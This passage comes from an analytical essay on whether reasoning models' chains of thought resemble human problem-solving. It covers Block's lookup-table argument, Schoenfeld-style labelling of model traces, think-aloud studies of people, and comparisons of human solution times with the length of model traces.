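Philosophers have disputed this conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott (2013) points out that if scientists ever develop a computational model of the human mind, the table could be an "optimized" version of it, and it would then be odd to call the program trivial. Neither objection changes the fact that, for any fixed set of questions, a system that looks up stored replies can produce exactly the same text as one that works them out. A comparison of records needs only this narrower point.

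No language model could be a complete table of this kind. Even a conversation of 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible forms, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But a model could still recall a stored solution to one famous problem and work out the answer to the next. Block's word "echoes" suits the recalled solution. He uses it for a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's play is brilliant, but it only echoes his opponents' intelligence.

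A trace on a well-known competition problem may similarly echo whoever published the solution. A correct solution to a previously unsolved problem cannot be an echo in this sense, although parts of the method may be. Block would also credit the machine, rather than its makers, with the results if they had built in general ways of learning and solving problems.

### Why human-like wording is weak evidence

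Since models learn from human text, one would expect them to sound human whether or not they reason in a human way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. Let *S* be the hypothesis that the model shares the relevant process with people, and *I* the hypothesis that it only imitates their writing. If these are the only possibilities, then after observing evidence *E*,

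P(*S* | *E*) = P(*E* | *S*) P(*S*) / [P(*E* | *S*) P(*S*) + P(*E* | *I*) P(*I*)]

Here P(*E* | *S*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the process is shared, and P(*E* | *I*) is its probability under imitation.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a reader begins with P(*S*) and P(*I*) both at 0.5, and the evidence is a trace with backtracking phrases such as "wait, that doesn't work". A model that shared the human process might write such phrases with probability 0.9, and an imitator trained on thousands of them might do so with probability 0.8. The probability of *S* given the trace is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, so the trace should barely change the reader's mind.

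A test that an imitator would usually fail gives stronger evidence. For example, an experimenter might change a number in the middle of the working to see whether the answer changes as it would for a person who was using that number. If the probability of passing is 0.9 under a shared process and 0.2 under imitation, then from the same even odds the probability of a shared process rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. Both observations are equally likely under a shared process, so the test is more informative only because an imitator is less likely to pass it.

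Reading more traces does not solve the problem, because the traces are not independent evidence. One training process produced them all, and a model that has picked up the habit of writing "wait" will keep writing it. If they were independent, ten traces with backtracking phrases would raise the probability from 50% to about 76%. The match was stronger evidence in the case of GPS because the second probability in the formula was low. A program that had never processed a student's transcript was unlikely to reproduce a student's order of steps by imitation.

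A model may both imitate human text and share a process with people, though this calculation treats the two as alternatives. To predict the next line of a human solution, a model often has to get the mathematics right. After the factor pair 1 × 45, a solution is likely to continue with *n* = 22, and one way to predict the 22 is to do the same arithmetic as a person. Training on human text could therefore teach a model some of the procedures that people use, along with their phrases. The right intermediate value for a problem with new numbers deserves more weight than a word like "Wait", which fits almost anywhere, because the value is much harder to produce by habit alone.

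### When the resemblance is missing

It would be just as wrong to infer that a model cannot do mathematics because its working looks strange. Block imagines that people trade with Martians, read their journals and enjoy their films before psychologists discover that Martian minds work quite differently from human ones. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide then that the Martians had never been intelligent. He denies that at least one kind of process, the lookup table, is intelligent, but he does not require all intelligent systems to share a process. In formal proof search, a program looks for a sequence of steps that a computer can check, and it can find correct proofs without working the way people think.

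Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call the assumption that a model's strategy cannot be truly general if it differs from the human one "mechanistic chauvinism". They instead judge a model's computation by how general and flexible it is. They say a model that has learned an addition algorithm people do not use can still add if the algorithm works for new numbers. A model that had only memorised a table of sums could not add, because it would have no way to work out a sum outside the table.

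They describe a second bias, assuming that a failure always shows a lack of ability. They distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, its computational capacity to meet the standard under ideal conditions. A student who cannot multiply two large numbers mentally may succeed with pen and paper. A reasoning model may likewise fail with a small token allowance and succeed with a larger one.

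Unequal conditions can distort comparisons with people in the same way. In one study, people handled complicated nested sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Interference can also occur inside the model. Millière and Rathkopf cite a small network trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network had already formed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept hurting its performance on new sums until further training removed them.

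This defence could excuse too much if anyone could blame a failure on something other than the ability in question. Millière and Rathkopf discuss puzzles in which a model has to continue a pattern of letters. Models did well with the ordinary alphabet and worse when researchers scrambled it. Some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version required counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf find the reply plausible but admit that people have to keep track of positions too.

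They answer by treating each excuse as a hypothesis and testing it, either by removing the obstacle or by looking inside the model. That is reasonable, but competence under ideal conditions is still less than capability, because someone who relies on a model for a long calculation needs it to succeed under the conditions they actually have.

### The case against calling traces thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn against the opposite mistake and ask researchers to stop describing intermediate tokens, their term for a chain of thought, as "reasoning" or "thinking". They think the description is wishful, has little evidence to support it, gives people false confidence and sends research in unproductive directions. Models may produce human-sounding working because such working is common in the human writing they were trained on, and any meaning a reader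 finds in it may be a coincidence.

Kambhampati and colleagues also question the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in its model's traces. They argue that a model has no internal state comparable to the change of mind that leads a person to say "aha", and that its next round of computation differs from the last only because the text is one token longer. They are right that the word itself adds little, but their argument does not show what earlier computation made "aha" a likely token. That computation may have depended on a real change in the state of the problem, or only on the fact that people often write "aha" at such points.

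Much of their evidence comes from small models trained to find paths through mazes. The training traces were records of a standard search algorithm, so the researchers could check every step, which is very hard with ordinary prose. Correct traces were only loosely correlated with correct paths. When the researchers gave a model a grid with no walls, where the search is trivial, it often wrote an extremely long trace and still failed. Trace length is therefore a poor measure of problem difficulty, at least for these models on unfamiliar inputs. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), the same group trained models on traces that belonged to other mazes, and the models did not lose accuracy.

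These results show that a trace can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean, but they do not show that this happens when a large model trained on a great deal of mathematics writes out a factorisation. *Beyond Semantics* grants that traces help performance and may be interpretable to researchers who study a model's internal mechanisms. Kambhampati and colleagues make a similar exception. They ask whether the written steps lead logically to the answer, and say that their main argument is not about whether traces are human-like.

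They also offer a tentative explanation of why meaningless text might help. Perhaps the model learns to add to the problem *T* some further text *A* that makes success more likely:

P(correct answer | *T* + *A*) > P(correct answer | *T*)

This inequality would hold whether *A* was a correct list of factor pairs or a string of gibberish that happened to have the same effect, so the explanation leaves open whether the mathematical content of a trace contributes to that effect.

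Their warning about false confidence has more direct support. In an experiment by members of the group, people who could not check an answer themselves were more likely to trust it, right or wrong, when they were shown a trace or a summary of one. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust should come from checking the solution. This is good advice in mathematics, where a proof can be checked without knowing how anyone found it, but checking one proof does not show whether the model could solve the next problem.

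Kambhampati and colleagues mostly warn about different inferences than Millière and Rathkopf do, and the two warnings are compatible. They come closest to disagreeing about whether models use what they write. Millière and Rathkopf cite studies of model internals in which several components extract information from the intermediate steps and assemble an answer. Kambhampati and colleagues reply, in effect, that such findings don't justify an ordinary reader in taking the text at face value. Both could be right, since a model might use the number 22 in its working without using the sentence that explains where 22 came from.

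Suppose a model solves *n*² + 45 with a flawless trace and then answers 2 for *n*² + 46, where the right answer is 0. These results don't show whether the model made a slip or never understood the method. It may have run out of tokens before checking that *n* was whole, in which case a higher token limit should fix the error. The same check should also give 0 for 50, 54 and 58. If the model has plenty of tokens and still reports solutions for those numbers, it has not reliably learned the method, however well it explained the first problem.

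## Model traces labelled with categories from human problem-solving

Newell and Simon could compare their program with a student line by line. A reasoning model's trace on one hard problem often runs to hundreds of sentences, so researchers who want to measure how closely its structure resembles human reasoning usually label each sentence by its function and count the labels. Some have taken their labels from Schoenfeld's episodes.

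### From sentences to a transition table

Suppose a model has to find how many positive integers *n* make *n*² + 21 a perfect square. The eight sentences below are invented, and their labels follow Schoenfeld's scheme as researchers have adapted it for models.

| | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We need the number of positive integers n for which n² + 21 is a square. | Read |
| 2 | Maybe small values will be enough. | Explore |
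| 3 | n = 1 gives 22 and n = 2 gives 25, so 2 works. | Implement |
| 4 | But could a larger n work too? | Explore |
| 5 | If n² + 21 = m², then (m − n)(m + n) = 21. | Analyze |
| 6 | The pair 1 × 21 gives n = 10, and 3 × 7 gives n = 2. | Implement |
| 7 | Let me check 10: 100 + 21 = 121 = 11². | Verify |
| 8 | Both values work, so the answer, 2, is correct. | Verify |

In this scheme, a Read sentence restates the problem, and an Explore sentence offers a tentative idea. An Analyze sentence deduces a relationship, an Implement sentence carries out a calculation, and a Verify sentence judges a result. A Plan sentence announces the next step, and a Monitor sentence is a brief interjection such as "Hmm" or "Wait".

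Eight sentences have seven transitions from one sentence to the next. In the next table, each row is a label and each column is the label that immediately follows it.

| | Read | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Analyze | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Implement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explore | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Verify | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

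Dividing each count by its row total estimates how likely one label is to follow another. Here Explore is followed by Analyze half the time and by Implement the other half, although a real study needs thousands of sentences for such fractions to be reliable.

A study also has to show that different people apply the labels in the same way. Suppose a second annotator agrees with every label except the one on sentence 5, which she calls Implement because rearranging an equation is a calculation. The two annotators agree on 87.5% of the sentences, but they would have agreed on some by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

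κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both annotators had assigned their labels in random order. In the example *p*ₑ is 15/64, so κ is about 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. That is a good score, but the second annotator's transition table is quite different from the first's. In hers, Explore always leads to Implement, and Analyze never occurs.

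### Schoenfeld's labels on DeepSeek-R1

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, were early to apply these labels to a reasoning model. They collected DeepSeek-R1's responses to 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college-admission test. Annotators then labelled by hand the 3,087 sentences in 38 of the responses, two for each of the 19 skills in the test. They also gave each paragraph one of three broader labels, so a sentence planning a check could be labelled Plan inside a paragraph labelled Verify.

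Two of the researchers tested a labelling guidebook on five responses and revised it, and three trained annotators then labelled the rest. The paper gives no figure for how well these people agreed with one another, but it reports that GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, matched the human labels on 80.5% of the sentences in a test set (κ = 0.76). GPT-4.1 matched 74% of the human paragraph labels with the guidebook but only 44% without it or any examples, so the categories are not obvious from the text alone. Some of the guidebook's rulings also fit its own definitions poorly. Analyze should involve no concrete calculation, but "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7" counts as Analyze.

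In the hand-labelled sentences, Implement followed Plan 40% of the time. After an Explore sentence, the next was another Explore in 34% of cases, Analyze in 25% and Implement in only 4%. After an Implement sentence, the next was another Implement in 63% of cases and Verify in 18%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues see "a strong alignment with human behaviors" in this table, but they have no comparable table for humans. The question bank includes a written solution to each problem but no recordings of people solving them. Some of the pattern also follows from the definitions, since a calculation will usually come after a sentence that announces one, whether a person or a model is writing. Schoenfeld's timelines cannot directly supply the missing comparison, because his episodes could last many minutes and these labels cover one sentence each.

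### Fifteen models on olympiad problems

In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025), Li, Fan and colleagues extended the method to 15 models and 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. The models wrote 410,991 sentences, too many to label by hand, so the researchers built ThinkARM, a system that uses GPT-5 to label them. GPT-5 receives the guidebook, the problem and the labels of earlier sentences, and must justify each label it chooses. ThinkARM also uses an eighth label, Answer, for sentences that state a result.

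People had labelled all the traces for nine of the problems, 7,067 sentences in total, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs on 86% of the sentences (κ = 0.83). Its most common mistake was labelling Analyze sentences as Implement, as in the invented example. It did this for 225 of the 1,407 Analyze sentences (16%).

Good average agreement can hide a bias that affects one model more than another. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of people and a language model to judge whether sentences by an open model, OLMo-3, revised earlier work. Reinforcement learning raised the share of revisions from 1.3% to 15.9% according to the panel, but lowered it from 26.0% to 12.9% according to the language model, even though the two agreed fairly well overall (kappa 0.64). The audit covered only 60 sentences, and another language model found an increase, as the panel did.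 This problem is less likely to affect ThinkARM, because GPT-5's agreement with people was higher and was about the same for reasoning models as for others.

The table below gives the share of tokens that ThinkARM assigned to four of the labels.

| Model | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B, reasoning on | 25.6% | 36.9% | 11.6% | 10.5% | 12,931 |
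| Qwen-3-32B, reasoning off | 13.0% | 65.8% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 2,649 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.8% | 36.4% | 9.2% | 10.2% | 9,250 |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 40.8% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 690 |
| o3-mini, final answer only | 31.9% | 35.3% | 1.0% | 4.7% | 1,027 |

The two rows for Qwen-3-32B are the most useful because they compare the same model with reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on nearly tripled the tokens used for calculation, from 1,742 to 4,767, but increased those used for exploring more than fiftyfold, from 26 to 1,495. This difference is much too large to be the result of labelling errors.

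OpenAI's o3-mini is also a reasoning model, but its raw traces are hidden, so the researchers could label only its final answers. The shares of Explore and Verify in those answers are similar to those for GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering. A comparison of DeepSeek-R1's trace with o3-mini's answer therefore partly reflects what each company publishes.

Li, Fan and colleagues also divided each trace into 25 equal parts to see where the labels fell. Reading, analysis and planning were most common early on, calculation peaked in the middle, and verification increased towards the end, which is roughly Pólya's order. Many individual traces repeatedly returned to earlier stages, but an average over many traces can hide this. Explore–Monitor and Monitor–Explore were among the sequences that best distinguished reasoning traces from other responses. But this result is based only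 on whether a sequence occurs at least once, and a 10,000-token trace has many more chances to contain any given sequence than a 700-token answer.

Reasoning models also differ, particularly on easy problems. On 50 school-level word problems, 56% of Qwen-3-32B's tokens in its reasoning mode were labelled Verify, compared with 8% of DeepSeek-R1's. Two models with similar profiles on olympiad problems can therefore have very different profiles on other problems, so a profile from one set of problems does not describe how a model reasons in general.

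### Exploration, wrong answers and shorter traces

To find out which patterns went with correct answers, Li, Fan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 500 traces from five open-weight reasoning models. The inputs were the length of the trace, the share of each label, and the number of each kind of transition. The model estimates the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …))

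where each *x* is one of these features, measured in standard deviations from its average, and each *w* is a weight fitted to the data. The fitting method sets many weights to zero to keep the result readable.

The share of a trace labelled Explore had the largest weight, −0.54. With everything else equal, a trace with one standard deviation more exploring had about 42% lower odds of being correct. Transitions from Explore to Monitor (+0.41) and to Analyze (+0.31) went with correct answers, while transitions from Explore straight to Verify (−0.45) or Answer (−0.41) went with wrong ones. Li, Fan and colleagues suggest that in successful traces, uncertainty leads to new analysis, and that checking too early means checking an undeveloped idea.

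That would fit Schoenfeld's view that monitoring separates good problem-solvers from poor ones. Another explanation is that hard problems cause both more exploring and more wrong answers, and the features did not include difficulty. The weights therefore don't show that a model would do better if it explored less or wrote "wait" more often.

ThinkARM also shows that training a model to write less can cut verification disproportionately. The starting model, a small one trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, wrote 9,897 tokens per problem on average. L1, a method that trains a model to keep to a requested length, cut the total by 75% and verification by 85%. ThinkPrune, which trains under a token limit, cut the total by 59% and verification by 70%. Both also cut analysis by a larger percentage than the total. A third method, by Arora and Zanette, was gentler and left the balance of labels closer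 to the original.

Traces can get shorter and still keep about the same share of checking. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) reuses the ThinkARM labels to test a method that trains a model on its own confidence. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the traces got shorter while the shares of Implement, Explore and Verify hardly changed. Developers trying to save money can thus alter, deliberately or not, how closely a trace's structure resembles a person's reasoning.

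### Going back over old ground

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, by Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, divides traces into units larger than sentences. The researchers read DeepSeek-R1's traces and found four stages. The model first defines the problem, then breaks it into parts and reaches an interim answer, which they call the bloom cycle. It then reconsiders that answer in reconstruction cycles, and finally commits to an answer. GPT-4o labelled these stages in 400 traces, 100 of them mathematical, and the researchers inspected the labels.

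Some reconstruction cycles try a new approach, but many return to an idea the model has already examined, which the researchers call rumination. One problem is to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. DeepSeek-R1 treated the three as a block and quickly got the correct answer, 720. It then fixed Pierre's seat and got 240, which counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. By the thirteenth cycle, the trace had returned to 240 and to the question of which answer was correct, and by the twentieth it had also reached 480. The researchers measured rumination by counting repeated five-word sequences, and found that it increased with problem difficulty.

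*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* treats the rumination in this trace as a difference from people, because a person who was really tracking their own confidence would not keep reopening a question they had just declared settled. A count of labels would record the same behavior as frequent reconsidering. However, the paper's comparison relies on the psychological literature, not on people who attempted the same problems. Schoenfeld's students also persisted with approaches that were not working, so rumination may distinguish the model from experts but not from people in general.

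Not all reasoning models go through these stages. Qwen3 went through the same four stages, but OpenAI's gpt-oss wrote much shorter traces without the reconstruction cycles. DeepSeek filtered and corrected some of its training examples, which may be why its model's traces follow a familiar human pattern.

### Does a checking sentence check anything?

Each label describes what a sentence appears to do, so a sentence can be labelled Verify without checking anything. Work from 2026 partly tests whether such sentences do what they appear to do.

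Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, label each step and mark which earlier steps it draws on, so they can follow an error through a trace. Two annotators independently labelled each of 31 traces, and their agreement was 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Most earlier schemes of this kind have no measure of agreement between people. Language models then labelled 1,260 traces on mathematics, science and debating topics.

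When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, 64% of the original steps were valid, compared with 84% of the replacements. On the mathematics and science problems, 78% of the steps that reasoning models approved of in later comments were correct, compared with 46% of those they rejected. Another language model judged which steps were correct, so these figures are approximate, but they would be hard to explain if the checking were unrelated to whether the steps were correct.

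Models mostly pick up the habit of writing "wait" from their training text, and they can improve greatly without it. Kou and colleagues examined 18 cases in which reinforcement learning started from a model that did not use the word. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the cases "wait" remained almost absent. By contrast, 13 of 14 such models picked it up when developers trained them on other models' reasoning traces. When a model does use the word, it can be a sign of an error. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" after 74% of passages in which the researchers had planted an arithmetic error, and after 25% of passages without one.

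Even a sentence that responds to errors may not be connected to the rest of the trace as a reader would assume. Lee and colleagues compared the links they saw between steps in the text with how much hiding one step changed a model's predictions for a later one. This measurement predicted the links little better than assuming that each step depends on the ones just before it.

### Categories made for people

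Schoenfeld's labels could make a trace look more human than it is. If annotators must put every sentence into a category from research on people, every trace will read as a sequence of human activities, even when the text is odd. Under the guidebook, annotators also use Monitor for comments that do not fit neatly elsewhere. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), which uses 17 categories, treats human thought processes only as "descriptive templates" for what models write.

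Other researchers have tried to derive the categories from the models. For *TRACES* (2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote free-form descriptions of 6,897 steps, and the researchers merged the hundreds of resulting tags by hand. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that sorting traces by hand is subjective and may miss subtle patterns, and builds its categories automatically. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) looks for recurring patterns in a model's internal activity as it writes each sentence. Some of these patterns matched familiar behaviours such as reflection and backtracking, and others had no counterpart among the human labels. People still have to name what these methods find, but a category that emerges without anyone looking for it is better evidence of how a model reasons than one that annotators had to use.

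Labelling model traces does not replace recordings of people. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) uses recordings of learners working with a tutoring program. At each step, a language model generated what the learner might say next, and the researchers compared this with what the learner said. The model's versions were too coherent, too wordy and too confident. But the model was imitating a student rather than solving the problem itself, and the study did not use Schoenfeld's labels. A direct test would apply the same labels to people and models working on the same problems, and one study with 1,346 human transcripts comes closer.

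## People and models given the same problems

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, asked people to think aloud while working on 30 problems and gave the same problems to 15 reasoning models, collecting 1,346 human transcripts and 450 model traces. Because the problems were the same, differences between the transcripts and the traces cannot come from the choice of problems, as they could when researchers compared model traces with older studies of people.

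### Thirty everyday problems

Only ten of the 30 problems are mathematical. These are story problems, which put a calculation into an everyday setting, such as working out a travel time from a distance and a speed. Another ten ask for a diagnosis and a remedy. In one, a close friend takes a day or two to answer text messages but is attentive in person. The last ten are case analyses, which have several interested parties and no single right answer. The researchers wrote all the problems to be solvable without specialist knowledge.

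The transcripts came from 236 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They were not mathematicians, and they tried about six problems each on average. The models were open-weight, ranged from very small to medium-sized, and are all weaker than the best models of 2026. Each model tried each problem once.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues drew up a list of 28 "cognitive elements" from research on human thinking. Some are operations, such as verification and backtracking. Others concern how people monitor and steer their own thinking, including self-awareness (judging what one knows and can do) and context awareness (taking account of one's circumstances and of other people). A few are properties of a whole argument, such as logical coherence. Several elements can apply to the same sentence, whereas Schoenfeld's scheme gives each sentence one label. GPT-4.1 scored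 every element in every trace as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present), using instructions that the researchers had developed on a small set of human transcripts.

Longer traces contain more elements, and the models wrote more than the people said, with a median of 475 words against 326. The researchers therefore adjusted each score *s* for the number of words *w* in the trace:

*s*′ = *s* × log 368 / log *w*

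Here 368 is the median length of all the traces. An element that is clearly present scores 2.04 in a human transcript of typical length and 1.92 in a typical model trace, so the adjustment is usually small.

Every element that appeared in the human transcripts also appeared in the model traces. After the adjustment, 25 of the 28 elements had higher average scores in the models. For example, the score for putting steps in order was 67% higher. The scores for context awareness and self-awareness were higher in people, by 22% and 7.5% respectively. The remaining exception, spatial organization, hardly occurred in either group.

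The higher scores for models come partly from comparing their writing with people's speech. As Ericsson and Simon argued, people leave well-practised steps unsaid, and Li, Kargupta and colleagues accept that their transcripts may understate what the participants did. Omitted steps cannot easily explain why people scored higher on the other two elements, but the choice of problems might. In the problem about the friend, one participant talked about why slow replies hurt, while a model analysed the situation as an outsider. That difference might disappear on a mathematical problem, such as factorising a polynomial.

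### Wrong answers that sound right

The next table gives the average adjusted scores for four elements in correct and incorrect traces. Evaluation here means judging whether the work as a whole is going well, while verification means checking a particular step or result.

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | about 1.8 |
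| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluation | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

When people went wrong, their reasoning tended to become incoherent, and more of it consisted of remarks about their own limits, such as not being good at this type of problem. The models' incorrect traces were almost as coherent as their correct ones. A teacher who looks for confused reasoning would therefore miss many of a model's failures. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that language models may produce locally consistent text by default, even when their reasoning fails.

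The models' verification score was nearly four times as high in correct traces as in incorrect ones, while people's was less than twice as high. The models also backtracked more often when they were right, but people backtracked about equally often in right and wrong attempts.

The kind of problem may explain much of the difference in verification between the models' correct and incorrect traces. The models' verification score was 0.76 lower on case analyses than on story problems, a larger gap than the 0.58 between correct and incorrect traces. If most of the errors came from case analyses, verification would be associated with success even if it made no difference on any single problem. Something like this is plausible, because in the researchers' larger collection of model traces, the smallest model got 58% of story problems right but only 5% of case analyses. The averages imply that about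 four-fifths of the models' traces on the 30 problems were correct, so the last column of the table describes only about 90 traces.

The loss of coherence in people is harder to explain this way, because their coherence score was 0.37 lower on case analyses than on story problems but 0.79 lower in incorrect attempts than in correct ones. However, the grading may have made incorrect human attempts look less coherent. GPT-4.1 judged each response against a reference answer. For problems without a checkable answer, the reference was a response by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a response counted as correct if it was at least as good. People met this standard in 38% of their attempts. On a case analysis, a rambling spoken answer may have lost to a polished written one even when the person's judgement was sound.

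The models also did much less verification and evaluation on case analyses than on story problems, while people did only slightly less. Goal management, or setting and adjusting goals along the way, rose slightly in people (by 0.08) and fell in models (by 0.38). Li, Kargupta and colleagues link this pattern to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. If they are right, a model should check its work more on competition mathematics than on a research question for which nobody yet knows what to prove, although this is a large extrapolation from problems about friendships and business decisions.

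On the story problems, successful people and successful models both tended to start by reasoning forward from the given facts. Their reasoning was thus similar in structure on problems that are at least mathematical, but a person who knows a distance and a speed has few other sensible places to start. More generally, the elements that best predicted success were largely the same in people and models, which the researchers suggest may reflect what the problems require of any reasoner.

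The researchers also turned the order of elements in successful model traces into written instructions, which they put before new problems to guide the models' reasoning. The five most accurate models gained 5.3 percentage points on average, while the five least accurate lost 3.6. Following a good structure apparently helps models that can already carry out the steps but can hinder weaker ones.

### What people say while playing the Game of 24

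In the Game of 24, a player gets four numbers between 1 and 13 and has to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. Every position is a short list of numbers, so researchers can describe an attempt precisely. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, asked 640 people to think aloud while playing ten hands each, with three minutes per hand. A program reminded them to speak if they fell silent. After removing recordings with nothing relevant in them, the researchers had 4,947 attempts by 541 people. They believe this is the largest think-aloud experiment yet.

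Suppose the numbers are 2, 5, 6 and 7. A player might say (this example is invented):

> Seven plus five is twelve, times two is twenty-four. But I haven't used the six. Six times four is twenty-four, so can I make four? Seven minus five is two, and two more is four. Got it.

Wurgaft and colleagues turn a transcript like this into a search graph. Each point is the set of numbers available at some moment, and each arrow is an operation that turns one set into another.

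| Step | From | To | What the player does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2, 5, 6, 7} | {2, 6, 12} | adds 7 and 5 |
| 2 | {2, 6, 12} | {6, 24} | multiplies 12 by 2, but the 6 is left over |
| 3 | {24} | {4, 6} | works backwards from the goal and sets a subgoal |
| 4 | {2, 5, 6, 7} | {2, 2, 6} | returns to the start and subtracts 5 from 7 |
| 5 | {2, 2, 6} | {4, 6} | adds 2 and 2, and reaches the subgoal |
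| 6 | {4, 6} | {24} | multiplies 4 by 6 |

The graph has six points and six arrows. It keeps the false start, the return to the beginning and the subgoal, but leaves out the player's wording. Researchers could graph a model's trace on the same hand in the same way, without counting words such as "hmm" as reasoning. The graph also leaves out some real thinking, and Wurgaft and colleagues note that it cannot represent remarks such as "There has to be some multiplication here."

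The researchers had language models write the graphs and used those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for their main analysis. It took less than two hours and cost $74, whereas they estimated that a person would have needed 816 hours. To test the coding, two of the researchers drew graphs for 50 attempts by hand. They measured disagreement by counting the changes needed to turn one graph into another, then dividing by the combined size of the graphs:

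*d* = changes / (larger number of points + larger number of arrows)

If a second coder left out the subgoal in the example, it would take one change to make the two graphs match, and *d* would be 1/12, or about 0.08. Graphs coded by each of the seven language models tested differed more from the two people's graphs than the people's graphs differed from each other, although the best model came close. Conclusions about average behaviour are therefore safer than conclusions about any single graph.

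People rarely worked backwards. Only 9% of attempts contained a subgoal, and most of these subgoals were pairs of numbers whose product is 24. Players solved 53% of hands when they set no subgoals, 65% when they set one, and 47% when they set more than one. The last figure may be lower because people set several subgoals when they were already struggling. These differences in success rate shrank or disappeared when another language model drew the graphs, so they are less certain than the other results.

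Players did much worse on hands that require division, solving 20% of them and 59% of the others. Of the players who failed on a hand that requires division, 47% never tried dividing. Players also tended to repeat the same short sequences of operations, so their searches were much more clustered than those of a program that made random legal moves.

Habits such as overlooking division could help test whether a language model searches for solutions as people do. If a model overlooked division on the same hands as people, that would be better evidence of a similar search than a shared correct solution. Successful players all have to reach 24, so people and models will share some steps whatever their methods, but nothing in the rules makes a player overlook division. The model might still have picked up the habit from human text. The game is already a popular test of language models' reasoning,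 but Wurgaft and colleagues compared their players only with the random program.

Their experiment also gives evidence on whether speaking changes the thinking. Another 60 people played silently. They solved 53% of the hands, compared with 49% for people who spoke while playing the same hands, and took about 118 seconds per hand instead of 125. The difference in speed was statistically reliable, but the difference in success was not quite reliable. The same hands were slow in both groups, so speaking seems to have slowed people down without much changing which hands they found hard.

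### Seconds and tokens

Solution times are easier to collect than transcripts and do not depend on what people choose to say. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda and colleagues, PNAS, November 2025) compared people's solution times with the lengths of models' reasoning traces. The seven tasks included arithmetic in digits and in words, several kinds of logic problem, and visual puzzles that involve working out the rule behind a pattern in a grid.

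Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that, within a task, DeepSeek-R1 tended to write longer traces on the problems that took people longer. The average correlation was 0.57, so differences in one quantity account for about a third of the variation in the other. Across tasks, the correlation between average trace length and average human time was 0.97. The correlation within tasks is the harder test, because the one across tasks is based on only seven points, one for each task, and the tasks differ so much in difficulty that many rough measures of work might put them in a similar order.

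MIT News summarised the finding as reasoning models and people having a similar "cost of thinking". In an account by the McGovern Institute, where the work was done, one of the researchers points out that the models' written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. He thinks the actual computation probably happens in an abstract form inside the model rather than in the text, much as people can think without language.

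Similar costs also do not imply similar methods. Take the two programs from the earlier example, which count the positive integers *n* for which *n*² + *k* is a perfect square. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the numbers of tests they need, then roughly *C*₁ = *k*/2 and *C*₂ = √*k*, which gives

log *C*₁ ≈ 2 log *C*₂ − log 2

This is the equation of a straight line, so the correlation between the logarithms of the two programs' amounts of work is almost exactly 1. The same problems are hard for both programs because a larger *k* means more work for each, even though one searches for solutions directly and the other factorises. The difference in method appears in the line's slope, 2, which a correlation does not measure. Pylyshyn's test of whether two systems slow down in the same pattern would distinguish these programs. It is harder to apply to people and models because nobody knows how many steps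 of reasoning correspond to a second or to a token.

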